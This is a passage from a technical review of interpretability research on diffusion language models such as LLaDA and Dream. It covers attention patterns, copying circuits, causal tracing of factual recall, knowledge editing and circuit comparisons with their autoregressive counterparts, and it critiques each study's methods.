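The first layers showed no clear difference between floating tokens and others. The difference was largest in the middle layers, where floating tokens had an advantage in both length and direction. After about layer 20, their only advantage was in direction. This resembles what *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports for the first token in autoregressive models, which has a short key that points in nearly the same direction as the queries.

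By this measure, attention to structure is strongest in the middle of the network, so "shallow" is a poor description. The second half of the claim has some support, because the heads that attend most to relevant passages are concentrated in middle and deep layers. Dai and colleagues didn't disable any heads to see whether the answers depended on them.

They also credit floating with helping DLMs use retrieved documents. Adding retrieved documents raised average scores by about 19.5 points in the DLMs and 8.5 in the AR models. Most of that gap comes from LLaDA, which gained 25.7 points. Dream gained 13.2, while Qwen, a much closer comparison for Dream, gained 9.6. No experiment changed the floating itself, so differences in training could explain the gap just as well.

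In their maps of attention across documents, attention in LLaDA and Dream followed the relevant document when it moved, while in Llama and Qwen the start token still dominated. But these maps also show only attention weights, not value vectors. If most of the attention on the start token contributes almost nothing, the autoregressive models could be using the document just as much through their remaining attention.

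Attention can be a better guide to influence once sinks are excluded. *DAWN* (2026), a method for faster decoding, filters them out and links two masked positions when one attends strongly to the other. Revealing the token at the attended position changed the prediction at the other position much more than revealing a token did in an unlinked pair. But linked positions are probably also closer together, so a fairer test would compare linked and unlinked pairs at equal distances.

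### Distance and extra masks

Changing the input is another way to see which context a DLM uses. In *Masks Can Be Distracting*, Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions that required them to infer a rule, such as choosing the adjective, from examples. Each prompt contained 10 relevant examples and 40 irrelevant ones, and the answer was a single token.

LLaDA and Dream did best when the relevant examples were next to the question, even when the question was moved to the middle or start of the prompt. Their performance therefore depended on the examples' distance from the masked answer rather than from the end of the text. The models rely more on nearby text even though their attention is bidirectional.

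Dai and colleagues found, by contrast, that the position of the relevant document had fairly little effect on DLMs. The tasks may explain the difference. Piskorz and colleagues avoided ordinary retrieval because it is too easy at these lengths, where LLaDA already finds a single planted fact every time. Inferring a rule from scattered examples is harder, so distance can affect performance more.

Piskorz and colleagues then added masks after the answer position, ran a single pass and scored only the answer. The base and instruction-tuned versions of LLaDA lost up to 23 and 27 percentage points. With dots instead of masks, they lost up to 3 and 10 points, so most of the drop came from the masks rather than the extra length. Dream lost only 6 and 8 points with about 20 masks, and dots had a similar effect. LLaDA generally lost more when the prompt included more irrelevant examples.

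Researchers measured how sensitive the answer was to each token, meaning how much the answer's score would change if that token's embedding changed slightly. In the base version of LLaDA, the average sensitivity was 0.234 for the added masks and 0.005 for other tokens. In the base version of Dream, it was higher for the masks, at 0.282, although Dream lost much less accuracy. Like attention weights, these sensitivities don't measure how much a token harms the answer.

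Adding more masks lowers LLaDA's accuracy, so they evidently do more than provide a neutral place to send unused attention. Revealing the masked tokens over 40 steps recovered most of the lost accuracy, especially when the most confident predictions came first. The damage therefore matters most when a sampler fills many positions in a few steps.

Training can also reduce the effect. Piskorz and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA on pairs of inputs that differed only in the number of added masks, $n_1$ and $n_2$. Besides the usual loss, they penalized the difference between the two predictions for each masked answer token:

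$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_v \big|p_\theta(v \mid n_1) - p_\theta(v \mid n_2)\big|$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. This made LLaDA much less sensitive to extra masks and also reduced the base model's reliance on nearby examples. Fine-tuning without the penalty didn't have the same effect on mask sensitivity, so the architecture doesn't force masks to be distracting. LLaDA's original training just never taught it to ignore them.

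## How copying and factual recall are carried out

Researchers can't tell from attention weights alone how a DLM produces a particular word, so they also intervene on the computation. They have done this in some detail for copying a token from a repeated passage and for recalling a fact from training.

### Copying in autoregressive models

Suppose a text contains the tokens A B C and, later, A B again. A model that can copy should now predict C. AR models do this with the induction circuit, which consists of two kinds of attention head in different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity into the current position's hidden state, so the hidden state at C encodes that B came just before. In the later layer, an induction head at the second B attends to the position whose preceding token was B, which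 holds C, and raises C's logit.

The circuit needs at least two layers because the induction head uses the previous-token head's output from an earlier layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes experiments in which removing induction heads impaired copying in small attention-only AR models. Larger models use more heads for copying. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary AR models with 1.7 billion parameters.

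A DLM can't use this circuit unchanged. The AR induction head uses a visible token, the second B, to locate the previous B. A DLM predicts at a masked position, and every mask has the same embedding, so the embedding doesn't indicate which token to match.

### Matched models and the induction score

To see what DLMs do instead, Catruna and Radoi trained small AR models and masked DLMs with one, two or three attention layers and no feed-forward networks. The two families had the same architecture and training text, and differed only in the attention mask and the training objective. They trained each family three times at each depth.

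The test sequences consist of 256 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. Because the tokens are random, a model can do well only by copying. For the DLMs, the researchers masked some tokens in one copy and left the other copy intact. The intact copy comes first in the forward test and second in the reverse test. The AR models received the sequence without masks and predicted each of the same tokens from the text to its left.

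The induction score measures how much the repetition helps:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\log p(x_i \mid \text{repeated text}) - \log p(x_i \mid \text{control text})\Big]$$

Here $x_i$ is the correct token at the $i$-th of $N$ tested positions, and the control text has the same masks but no repetition. With natural logarithms, the result is in nats, and each nat multiplies the correct token's probability by about 2.7.

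One-layer models scored close to zero. Two-layer DLMs scored 4.13 nats on the forward test and 4.07 on the reverse test, so they copy from later text about as well as from earlier text. A gain of 4.13 nats multiplies the probability of the correct token by about 62. Perfect copying would score much higher, at least 10.8 nats, because the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and the control text contains no information about which one is correct.

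Catruna and Radoi then varied which of the four neighbours on each side of the mask were visible. Everything further away stayed visible, including the intact copy.

| Two-layer model | Neighbours visible | Score (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| AR | Left | 3.46 |
| DLM | Left | 2.23 |
| DLM | Left and right | 4.39 |

With only the left neighbours, the DLM does worse than the AR model. Its advantage comes entirely from seeing both sides, and its two-sided score of 4.39 is close to the sum of its two one-sided scores. Its left-only score may be weaker because the DLM has to divide the same number of heads between left and right context, while the AR model can use all of them for the left.

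### The two-way circuit

When a source passage X A Y is followed by a later passage X □ Y, where the box is a mask over A, the DLM can fill the mask by copying A from the source. In the first layer, one head attends to the token on the left and another to the token on the right. At both A and the mask, these heads record X as the left neighbour and Y as the right neighbour. In the second layer, induction heads at the mask attend to the position with the same neighbours and copy its token, A.

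The difference from the AR circuit lies in how the induction head finds its match. Let $e_i$ be the embedding of the token at position $i$, and $n_i$ what a first-layer head has written there about a neighbour. Leaving out smaller terms and scaling, the attention score from the current position $i$ to the source position $j$ is

$$\text{AR: } (W_Q e_i)\cdot(W_K n_j), \qquad \text{DLM: } (W_Q n_i)\cdot(W_K n_j)$$

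where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the matrices that produce queries and keys. The AR head compares a visible token with a recorded neighbour. The DLM head compares two recorded neighbours, because its own position holds only a mask. Catruna and Radoi broke the scores of the DLMs' induction heads into such terms, using versions of the models with the normalization removed so that the terms add up. The neighbour-to-neighbour term was 2.7 to 8.3, and every other term was below 2.4.

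The circuit was tested by replacing one head's output at a time with its average over text without repetition. The two-layer models scored 3.5 to 3.9 nats on the forward test after the normalization was gone. Replacing the main left-neighbour head's output lowered this score by 2.1 to 2.5 nats, and replacing the main right-neighbour head's output lowered it by 1.6 to 2.1 nats. Replacing the output of other first-layer heads had much less effect. In the second layer, four or five heads in each model put 25% to 70% of their attention on the correct source position, while the next-highest head put about 3% there.

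The left and right neighbours of a masked token can each steer the prediction independently, as shown by prompts in which they support different answers. For the query X □ Y, one source passage was X A Q, which matches on the left and supports A. The other was J B Y, which matches on the right and supports B. The models gave A and B nearly equal probability, with A at most 1.4 times as likely as B. When both passages supported A, it was 8 to 16 times as likely as B. Removing the left-neighbour head shifted the prediction towards B, and removing the right-neighbour head shifted it towards A.

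The circuit also uses slightly more context than the immediate neighbours. The score was 0.03 nats when no neighbour matched the source, 2.28 when one on each side did, and 4.29 when two on each side did. Longer matches added almost nothing. Copying worked even with 90% of the text masked if the two neighbours on each side stayed visible, but it nearly disappeared when the nearby tokens were masked. During generation, the circuit could therefore fill gaps beside visible words but would help little in the middle of a fully masked answer. To copy a long passage, the model would have to work outwards from the visible text over several denoising steps.

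It is unknown how much of this applies to LLaDA or Dream, because the models in the study have at most three layers and no feed-forward networks, and the text is random. Feed-forward networks can matter a lot for copying in AR models. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that in Pythia-70M, a small AR model, removing the strongest induction head lowered a copying score by 1.41, while removing the feed-forward network in the same layer lowered it by 2.16. DLMs that start from random tokens may also need a different circuit, because their corrupted positions don't all have the same embedding.

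### How autoregressive models recall facts

A model copies an answer from the text, but it has to retrieve a fact, such as who owns a company, from its weights. In the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", researchers call "Beats Music" the subject, "is owned by" the relation, and the answer "Apple" the object.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied such prompts in the AR models GPT-2 and GPT-J. They describe three steps. Early feed-forward networks add many facts about the subject to the hidden state at its last token. Information about the relation then moves to the final position of the prompt. Finally, attention heads at that position use the relation to pick out the right fact from the subject's hidden state.

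The first step can't depend on which relation the prompt is about when the relation comes after the subject, because the causal mask prevents the subject's tokens from attending to later ones. "Beats Music" has the same hidden states whether the rest of the prompt is about its owner or its founder. For the subject "Iron Man", the highest-scoring tokens from GPT-2's hidden state included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". When Geva and colleagues blocked the final position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%.

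In a diffusion language model, the subject's tokens can attend to the relation, so the model could look up only the fact it needs from the start. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) concludes that LLaDA and Dream do this.

### Causal tracing with masks

Guo and colleagues used causal tracing, which damages the input and then restores one internal state at a time to see which of them brings the answer back. It takes three runs. In the clean run, the subject and relation are visible and the object is masked. In the corrupted run, the subject is masked as well. The third run repeats the corrupted one, except that the hidden state at one layer and position takes its value from the clean run. The indirect effect of that state is

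$$\mathrm{IE} = \frac{p_3 - p_2}{p_1 - p_2}$$

where $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ are the probabilities of the correct object in the clean, corrupted and restored runs.

Suppose LLaDA has to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in □" and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.80. With the Eiffel Tower masked too, the probability drops to 0.05. If restoring one state brings it back to 0.65, the indirect effect is (0.65 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) = 0.8, so that state recovers 80% of what the model lost. (These numbers are invented.)

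In AR models, researchers often corrupt the subject by adding random noise to its embeddings. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, warn that noise can push a model into states that don't occur in normal use. In GPT-2 XL, the peak patching effect was two to five times as high with noise as when the subject was swapped for a similar one. Masked DLMs are trained on masked text, so masking the subject instead avoids much of this problem.

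### Looking up a fact in LLaDA

Guo and colleagues number LLaDA's layers from 0 to 31, so layer 0 is the first one after the embeddings. Restoring states at the subject's positions in the early layers gave these effects:

| Restored at the subject's positions | Indirect effect |
|---|---|
| Feed-forward network of layer 0 | −0.015 |
| Attention of layer 0 | 0.238 |
| Feed-forward networks of layers 1–8 | 0.781 |
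| Attention of layer 0 and feed-forward networks of layers 1–8 | 0.943 |
| Everything in layers 0–8 | 0.936 |

They interpret this as a two-stage lookup. Attention in layer 0 combines the subject with the relation, and the feed-forward networks in layers 1 to 8 then retrieve the fact for that combination. Together, the two stages recover almost the whole answer.

The figures show which components matter, but they don't establish that one stage depends on the other. The separate effects, 0.238 and 0.781, add up to 1.019, slightly more than the joint effect of 0.943. If each stage were useless without the other, the joint effect would be much larger than the sum. However, the test was unlikely to detect such a dependence, because the restored feed-forward outputs come from the clean run and so already reflect layer 0's normal computation.

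To find out what the attention in layer 0 contributes, Guo and colleagues let the subject's positions attend to only some of the tokens:

| Subject's positions attend to | Indirect effect | Share of full effect |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 0.238 | 100% |
| All tokens except the attention sink | 0.187 | 79% |
| Relation only | 0.199 | 84% |
| Tokens within the subject only | 0.049 | 21% |
| Themselves only | 0.008 | 3% |
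| Masks only | −0.008 | 0% |

Attending only to the relation preserves 84% of the effect, so most of layer 0's contribution at the subject's positions comes from the relation's wording. The estimate is fairly rough because the 0.199 has a standard error of 0.044.

It is also unclear how this message could help so much. In the first layer, the information passed from a relation word depends only on that word, which is visible in both the clean and the corrupted run. The subject's identity can affect the message only by changing how much attention each relation word receives. Perhaps the pattern of attention weights across many heads is distinctive enough to identify some subjects, but Guo and colleagues don't test this.

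A separate experiment on Dream gives clearer evidence that the first layer writes the relation into the subject's position. Each query asked for one of four facts about a subject. The researchers compared the subject's hidden state after the first layer with its hidden states in four written statements, one for each fact. The closest match was the correct statement 54.3% of the time, against 25% by chance. Accuracy fell to 27.1% when they subtracted the relation's contribution to the first layer's attention, but was 54.4% when they subtracted a random contribution of the same size.

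In another experiment, replacing the relation's contribution with one from a query about a different fact raised the share of queries matched to that other fact from 14.9% to 56.4%. The relation therefore affects which fact the hidden state at the entity's position resembles. However, this experiment matched hidden states with written text, so it doesn't show that the feed-forward networks use the same information to recall facts from the weights.

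Guo and colleagues call the combined representation the factual access state. It depends on the entity, the query's wording of the relation, and which entity is visible. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The city where you can find the Eiffel Tower is" would produce different states, even though both prompts require the same fact.

### The apparent second lookup

Restoring a single layer usually has little effect in causal tracing, so Guo and colleagues began by restoring windows of ten adjacent layers. The effect of restoring the subject's positions peaked twice, in layers 0 to 8 and in layers 18 to 25, as if LLaDA retrieved each fact twice.

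In tests of one layer at a time, only the attention in layer 0 had a sizeable effect, and no feed-forward network had an effect above about 0.03. Eight networks with an effect of 0.03 each would add up to 0.24, and restoring all the feed-forward networks in layers 18 to 25 gave 0.207. The late peak is therefore about as high as expected if their small effects simply add up. The early feed-forward networks are just as weak individually, but restoring those in layers 0 to 8 together had an effect of 0.917, so they evidently interact in a way that the late ones don't.

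Patching a window of adjacent layers together raises a similar problem in autoregressive models. Zhang and Nanda found that this produces more pronounced peaks in GPT-2 XL than patching each layer separately and summing the effects.

Restoring complete hidden states in layers 18 to 25 recovers the whole answer, with an effect of 1.012. The residual stream already contains the retrieved fact by those layers, so the result shows that the fact is still present at the subject's positions, not that it is retrieved there.

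Guo and colleagues also restored the early layers while holding the late ones at their corrupted values, and the effect fell from 0.946 to 0.019. The retrieved fact must therefore pass through the late layers at the subject's positions before it reaches the mask. Holding the early layers at their corrupted values while restoring the late ones necessarily made no difference, because the early layers already have those values in the corrupted run.

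The fact moves to the masked position at around layers 25 to 28. Up to layer 24, restoring the subject's hidden state recovers 70% to 90% of the answer, and restoring the mask's hidden state recovers almost nothing. After that, the pattern reverses. For facts like these, a lens reading taken at the mask in layer 15 can't show the answer because the answer is still at another position, which may be one reason LLaDA's lens readings only become readable at about the depth where the fact moves.

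### How far the account generalizes

The same procedure gave similar results in Dream. The early effects were again at the subject's positions, and effects at the masked position dominated only in the last few layers. However, attention at the subject's positions mattered throughout layers 0 to 5, not just in layer 0, with an effect of about 0.25.

Dream's early attention may have little to do with diffusion, though. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced facts in Dream and in Qwen2.5, the autoregressive model Dream started from, and found a secondary contribution from early attention in both. In Qwen2.5 the subject can't attend to a relation that comes after it, so an early attention effect alone doesn't show that the relation has reached the subject. The experiment that subtracted the relation's contribution is better evidence that this happens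 in Dream.

If this account is right, an object should also work as a starting point when it is visible and the subject is masked. Guo and colleagues masked the subject in prompts such as "□ is in Paris". In LLaDA, the object's position then behaved as the subject's had. The feed-forward networks in layers 0 to 8 had an effect of about 0.9 at that position, and attention in layer 0 had an effect of about 0.45. A typical AR model can't use the object this way, because it would have to predict the subject before reading the object.

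Park and Jo agree that the early feed-forward networks at the subject's last token are the main site of recall in both DLMs and AR models. But they found much weaker peaks in the DLMs. Among facts that both models in a pair predicted with similar confidence, LLaDA's peak was 18% to 57% as high as LLaMA-3's, and Dream's was 41% to 72% as high as Qwen2.5's. They conclude that DLMs spread recall over more layers and positions.

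The two studies may conflict less than they appear to. Park and Jo restored one position at a time, while Guo and colleagues restored all of the subject's tokens together. If a DLM stores part of the information at each token of a long name, restoring only the last token would recover only part of the answer. Park and Jo also corrupted the subject with noise instead of masks. Testing both kinds of corruption on the same facts, restoring first one position and then all of the subject's positions, would show how much of the difference in results comes from the method.

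Both of these studies trace a single pass, whereas *TimeROME-DLM* (Yao, Song and colleagues, 2026) traced whole runs of eight denoising steps in LLaDA, restoring a state at one step and measuring the answer's probability at later ones. Restoring complete hidden states in layers 8 to 19 near the start of the run had the largest effects, while restoring attention or feed-forward outputs had little effect. Yao and colleagues conclude that the early feed-forward site found in AR models disappears in DLMs.

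That conclusion looks too strong, because they restored only one layer at a time. Guo and colleagues also found almost no effect from single feed-forward networks, even in early layers that have a large effect together. The averages also cover only eight facts. The timing is more informative, since restoring the subject can help only before the sampler has revealed a wrong answer, but the sample is too small to identify which steps matter most.

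### Editing facts as a test

If the early feed-forward networks look up facts, then changing their weights should change what the model recalls. Researchers treat the last matrix in such a network, $W$, as a memory that turns a key $k$ into a value $Wk$. The key is computed from the hidden state at the subject's position. To replace the old value with a new one, $v^*$, an editor updates the matrix to

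$$W' = W + (v^* - Wk)\,\hat{k}^{\top}, \qquad \hat{k}^{\top}k = 1$$

For the original key, $W'k = v^*$, as intended. A query with a different key $k'$ receives only a fraction $\hat{k}^{\top}k'$ of the change, such as 8% when $\hat{k}^{\top}k' = 0.08$.

Suppose an edit changes "The capital of France is Paris" to "The capital of France is Lyon." A forward question asks for the capital of France, while a reverse question asks which country has Lyon as its capital. According to Guo and colleagues, these questions have different access states, so an edit fitted to the forward question shouldn't affect the reverse one. They tested this on BAKE, a benchmark of edits with reverse questions. A reverse answer counts as correct if the model ranks it above the competing answer.

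| Edit | LLaDA, reverse | Dream, reverse | LLaDA, paraphrased | Dream, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 20.3% | – | – |
| Forward only | 22.5% | 20.1% | 73.0% | 88.4% |
| Forward and reverse | 42.0% | 73.0% | 65.5% | 87.5% |
| Forward and reverse, fitted with parts of the relation masked | 63.2% | 83.6% | 84.6% | 96.3% |

As predicted, the forward edit did not help with reverse questions. In LLaDA, reverse questions received about 8% of that edit on average, compared with 56% when the reverse direction had its own edit. Bidirectional attention lets a DLM answer questions in either direction, but it doesn't automatically connect the two.

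The improvement from 22.4% to 42.0% is weaker evidence, because the reverse edit trains the model to predict the subject from the new object. We would expect that training to improve answers to reverse questions under almost any theory of how facts are stored.

To test the role of wording (last row), Guo and colleagues fitted each edit to many versions of the statement with different parts of the relation masked, so that the edit would depend less on one phrasing. This raised LLaDA's score on reverse questions from 42.0% to 63.2%. The score was 63.8% when they kept the total number of versions the same as before, so using more versions doesn't explain the gain.

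The paper's own measurements suggest that most of this gain has a different cause from the one the theory emphasizes. If the problem were that reworded questions have different keys, masking parts of the relation should give those questions a much larger share of the edit. For paraphrased questions, the share barely changed, from 0.61 to 0.62, but the edit's effect on the answer more than doubled. For reverse questions, the share rose only from 0.56 to 0.61. The new value $v^*$ seems to have improved more than the match between keys, so the results support the claim about direction better than the claim about wording.

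A successful edit to a layer is also poor evidence that the model stores the fact there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared causal tracing with editing for 652 facts in GPT-J. Layer choice explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and each fact's tracing result explained only another 0.1%. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) made an AR model more truthful by editing 16 attention heads chosen with probes, but equally well-optimized edits to 16 random heads often worked just as well.

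Park and Jo tested this more directly in DLMs by editing different groups of layers. In LLaDA, edits worked best largely in the layers with the strongest tracing effects, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the two patterns diverged after the early and middle layers. Hase and colleagues compared individual facts, while Park and Jo compared averages across layers, so their findings don't contradict each other. The editing results support the traced location more convincingly for LLaDA than for Dream.

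### Answers longer than one token

Most of these tests use single-token answers, which a DLM can complete in one denoising step. Longer answers usually take several steps, so after the first step the network has to recall the rest of the fact with part of the answer already visible.

Park and Jo found that this matters a great deal for editing. They masked every answer token when fitting each edit, then had the model generate the answer one token at a time.

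| Tokens in the new answer | LLaMA-3 | LLaDA | Qwen2.5 | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 92% | 100% | 97% |
| 2 | 95% | 60% | 99% | 88% |
| 3 | 92% | 33% | 97% | 47% |
| 4 | 89% | 27% | 95% | 34% |

Suppose an edit changes the answer to "Inter Miami". LLaDA may then predict both words correctly while both are masked. Once "Inter" is visible, the next pass computes new hidden states from a different sequence, and the edit may no longer produce "Miami". Park and Jo took cases where LLaDA predicted every token correctly and revealed only the first token. In 33% to 53% of these cases, at least one of the remaining predictions became wrong. The revealed token was always correct, so an earlier mistake can't explain these errors.

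Fitting the edit to partly revealed answers as well raised LLaDA's success rate on four-token answers from 27% to 73% and Dream's from 34% to 80%. When Guo and colleagues added the same step to their own editor, the share of LLaDA's answers that were at least partly correct rose from 32.5% to 51.1% on open-ended questions it had answered wrongly before the edit.

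## The same tools on paired autoregressive and diffusion models

When Park and Jo edited facts with longer answers, the edits worked far less often in Dream than in Qwen2.5, the AR model it started from. Differences between these two models are easier to interpret than differences between unrelated models. LLaDA and Phi-1.5, for example, gave very different lens readings, but they also differ in size, vocabulary and training text. Dream and Qwen2.5 have the same layers and vocabulary, so researchers can compare an attention head in one with the same head in the other.

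Converting an AR model into a DLM changes the training objective, attention mask and training data together, so a difference between the paired models is an effect of the whole conversion. Shared starting weights also don't guarantee similar hidden states. *Don't Retrain, Align* (2026) points out that the usual conversion methods do nothing explicit to preserve them. But Goel and colleagues found that the similarities between Dream's layers closely follow those between Qwen2.5's, so much seems to survive in Dream.

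### Moving a weight update from one model to the other

Qin, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights*, tested how compatible such pairs remain. Let $A_b$ be the weights of an AR base model and $A_p$ its weights after further training, such as instruction tuning. They added the difference to the weights $D_b$ of the DLM made from the same base model:

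$$D = D_b + \alpha\,(A_p - A_b)$$

Applying Qwen2.5's instruction-tuning update to Dream raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 19.4 percentage points without further training. Qin and colleagues chose the update's strength $\alpha$ on one benchmark per model pair. On the remaining benchmarks, the gain averaged 4.8 points across three pairs. The update was trained for left-to-right generation but also improves Dream, so it presumably acts on computation that Dream still performs.

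They also trained Qwen2.5 and Dream separately on the same 100,000 mathematics examples. The two weight updates had a cosine similarity of only 0.009, though this is far above chance, because two random vectors with 7 billion coordinates typically have a cosine of about 0.00001. When added to Dream, the two updates changed its final-layer hidden states in much more similar directions. Models can therefore compute related things even when they look unrelated in a weight-by-weight comparison.

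### Scoring connections

*Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) examines which connections inside a network matter for a task, and whether converting an autoregressive model to a diffusion model changes them. It compares Qwen2.5-7B with Dream, and LLaMA-2-7B with DiffuLLaMA, a DLM adapted from it. The paper treats every attention head and feed-forward network as a node. An edge runs from one node to a later node that receives its output through the residual stream.

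Testing each edge separately would take too long, because even the smallest GPT-2 has 32,491 of them. Kong and colleagues used a faster estimate from Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. It needs a clean input, such as "The keys on the cabinet", and a corrupted one that calls for a different answer, such as "The key on the cabinet". If an edge carries $z$ on the clean input and $z'$ on the corrupted one, its score is

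$$(z' - z)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} g_k$$

where $g_k$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the receiving node's input, measured at $m$ blends of the two inputs. The score estimates how much the loss would change if the corrupted value replaced the clean one.

Suppose an edge carries 3 on the clean input and 1 on the corrupted one. The gradients at five blends of the two inputs are −0.8, −0.6, −0.4, −0.2 and 0, with the last measured on the clean input. The average gradient is −0.4, so the score is (1 − 3) × (−0.4) = 0.8. An older version of the method used only the gradient on the clean input and would score this edge 0.

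For the DLMs, Kong and colleagues kept the masks identical in both inputs and changed only visible words. They then kept the 1,000 edges with the largest scores in each model and compared the models with two measures:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|E_{\text{AR}} \cap E_{\text{DLM}}|}{|E_{\text{AR}} \cup E_{\text{DLM}}|}, \qquad \text{centre of gravity} = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\,A_\ell}{\sum_\ell A_\ell}$$

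Here $E$ is a model's set of edges and $A_\ell$ is the total score of the edges attached to nodes in layer $\ell$. The overlap is the same measure that *DLM-Scope* applied to Dream's active features at consecutive steps. If the AR model's totals were 1 in layer 4, 1 in layer 16 and 2 in layer 20, its centre of gravity would be (4 + 16 + 40)/4 = 15. If the DLM's totals were 3 in layer 2 and 1 in layer 18, its centre would be (6 + 18)/4 = 6.

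### Earlier layers on some tasks

Kong and colleagues used four tasks. In the indirect-object task, the model completes "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a toy to" with "Mary". In the greater-than task, it completes a year so that it is later than one already mentioned. In Countdown, it writes a whole equation that reaches a target number, and in infilling, it writes a phrase that fits the text on both sides. They call the first two tasks "causal", because the preceding text is enough to answer them, and the other two "global".

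| Task | Pair | Answer tokens | Edge overlap | Shared edges per 1,000 | Centre, AR | Centre, DLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | Qwen2.5 / Dream | 1 | 0.193 | 324 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| Indirect objects | LLaMA-2 / DiffuLLaMA | 1 | 0.088 | 162 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Greater-than | Qwen2.5 / Dream | 2 | 0.290 | 450 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| Greater-than | LLaMA-2 / DiffuLLaMA | 2 | 0.054 | 102 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
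| Infilling | Qwen2.5 / Dream | 3 | 0.225 | 367 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
| Infilling | LLaMA-2 / DiffuLLaMA | 4 | 0.018 | 35 | 13.1 | 3.9 |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5 / Dream | 12 | 0.008 | 16 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| Countdown | LLaMA-2 / DiffuLLaMA | 13 | 0.032 | 62 | 17.1 | 5.3 |

The centre of gravity is almost 12 layers earlier in both DLMs than in their AR partners on Countdown, but slightly later on the indirect-object task. Resampling the prompts or keeping as few as 50 edges per model barely changed this pattern.

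Kong and colleagues list 30 leading edges for each model. For Dream on Countdown, 14 are in the first two layers, 16 are in the last seven, and none are in between. For Qwen2.5, two are in the first layer and 28 are in the last eight. Dream therefore seems to rely more than Qwen2.5 on its earliest layers while still using the late ones. Its centre of 4.8 doesn't mean that it solves Countdown around layer 5. Similarly, the DLM in the made-up example has a centre of 6 but no activity near layer 6.

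Kong and colleagues attribute the shift to global constraints, but answer length explains the pattern just as well. In both pairs, the shift grows steadily with the number of tokens in the answer, which ranges from one in the indirect-object task to 12 or 13 in Countdown. A longer answer starts with more masks, and masked positions need attention in early layers to collect information from the surrounding tokens. Testing Countdown with all but one token of the equation visible would keep the global constraint but leave only one token masked, as in the indirect-object task.

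The infilling result for Dream also depends heavily on the number of denoising steps. The centre is at layer 3.8 with three steps, but at about 10.6 with two or four. As Kong and colleagues point out, Dream's centre is still earlier than Qwen2.5's in every case. But with two or four steps the shift is only about three layers, smaller than the shift of about four on greater-than, a task they classify as causal. Countdown is therefore the only global task on which Dream's shift seems reliably large.

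There is some causal evidence for Countdown too. When Kong and colleagues set the most important components in layers 2 to 8 of a DLM to zero, its accuracy fell from 91.2% to 35.2%. Removing random components or ones from later layers left it at 89.4%. The early components matter to the DLM, but the paper doesn't report the same test on its AR partner, Qwen2.5, which might also fail without important components in those layers.

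The Countdown problems were also easier than average for Dream. The researchers analysed only problems that both models in a pair solved, to avoid comparing a success with a failure. Qwen2.5 solved 23.6% of the full set and Dream solved 47.7%, with 20.3% solved by both. The analysis therefore left out the problems that only Dream solved, which make up more than half of its successes and are probably where its computation differs most.

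### Few shared edges, even on simple tasks

Kong and colleagues conclude that DLMs largely preserve inherited pathways on causal tasks and reorganize them on global ones. The edge overlap is much weaker evidence for this than the centres of gravity are for the shift in depth. On the indirect-object task, the paired models share at most about a third of their top edges. DiffuLLaMA shares less than a fifth of its edges with LLaMA-2 on every task. Dream shares more edges with Qwen2.5 on infilling than on indirect objects, which is the opposite of what the conclusion implies.

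The edges that survive are important. Removing these shared edges lowered accuracy on indirect objects to 28.1%, while removing an equal number of random unshared edges left it at 92.4%. But the shared edges may have had higher scores, and removing higher-scoring edges would do more damage whether or not they were inherited. A fairer control would remove unshared edges with similar scores.

Low overlap doesn't prove that conversion replaced the old pathways either. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that small changes in the data or settings can produce very different sets of edges within a single AR model. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) also notes this problem for the scoring method Kong and colleagues used. Corrupting the indirect-object sentences in a different way raised the overlap between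 Dream and Qwen2.5 from 0.193 to 0.390. Comparing Qwen2.5 with itself on two sets of prompts would show how much overlap to expect when the model hasn't changed.

Chance is a poor baseline because it is so low. LLaMA-2-7B has about 1.6 million edges, counted the same way that gives the smallest GPT-2 32,491, so two random sets of 1,000 edges would share fewer than one on average. Even the 16 edges that Dream and Qwen2.5 share on Countdown are far more than that.

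The lists of leading edges are also hard to reconcile with the reported overlaps. Dream's and Qwen2.5's lists share 12 of 30 edges on Countdown but only three on indirect objects. If the lists contain the highest-scoring edges, the two models' top 50 edges on Countdown must overlap by at least 12/88, or 0.14. Yet the highest overlap reported for any number of edges between 50 and 1,000 is 0.041. The lists may come from a different run or use a different ranking.

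Hanna and colleagues warn that overlap is no substitute for faithfulness. A set of edges is faithful if the model behaves the same way when every edge outside the set carries its corrupted value. A direct test of inheritance would keep only Qwen2.5's top edges intact in Dream and check whether Dream could still do the task. Kong and colleagues don't report such a test, and they say their 1,000 edges don't necessarily form a complete mechanism.

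### The logit lens on single components

Kong and colleagues also applied the logit lens to individual components. Instead of the whole residual stream, this version reads only what one attention head or feed-forward network adds:

$$z_c = W_U\,h_c$$

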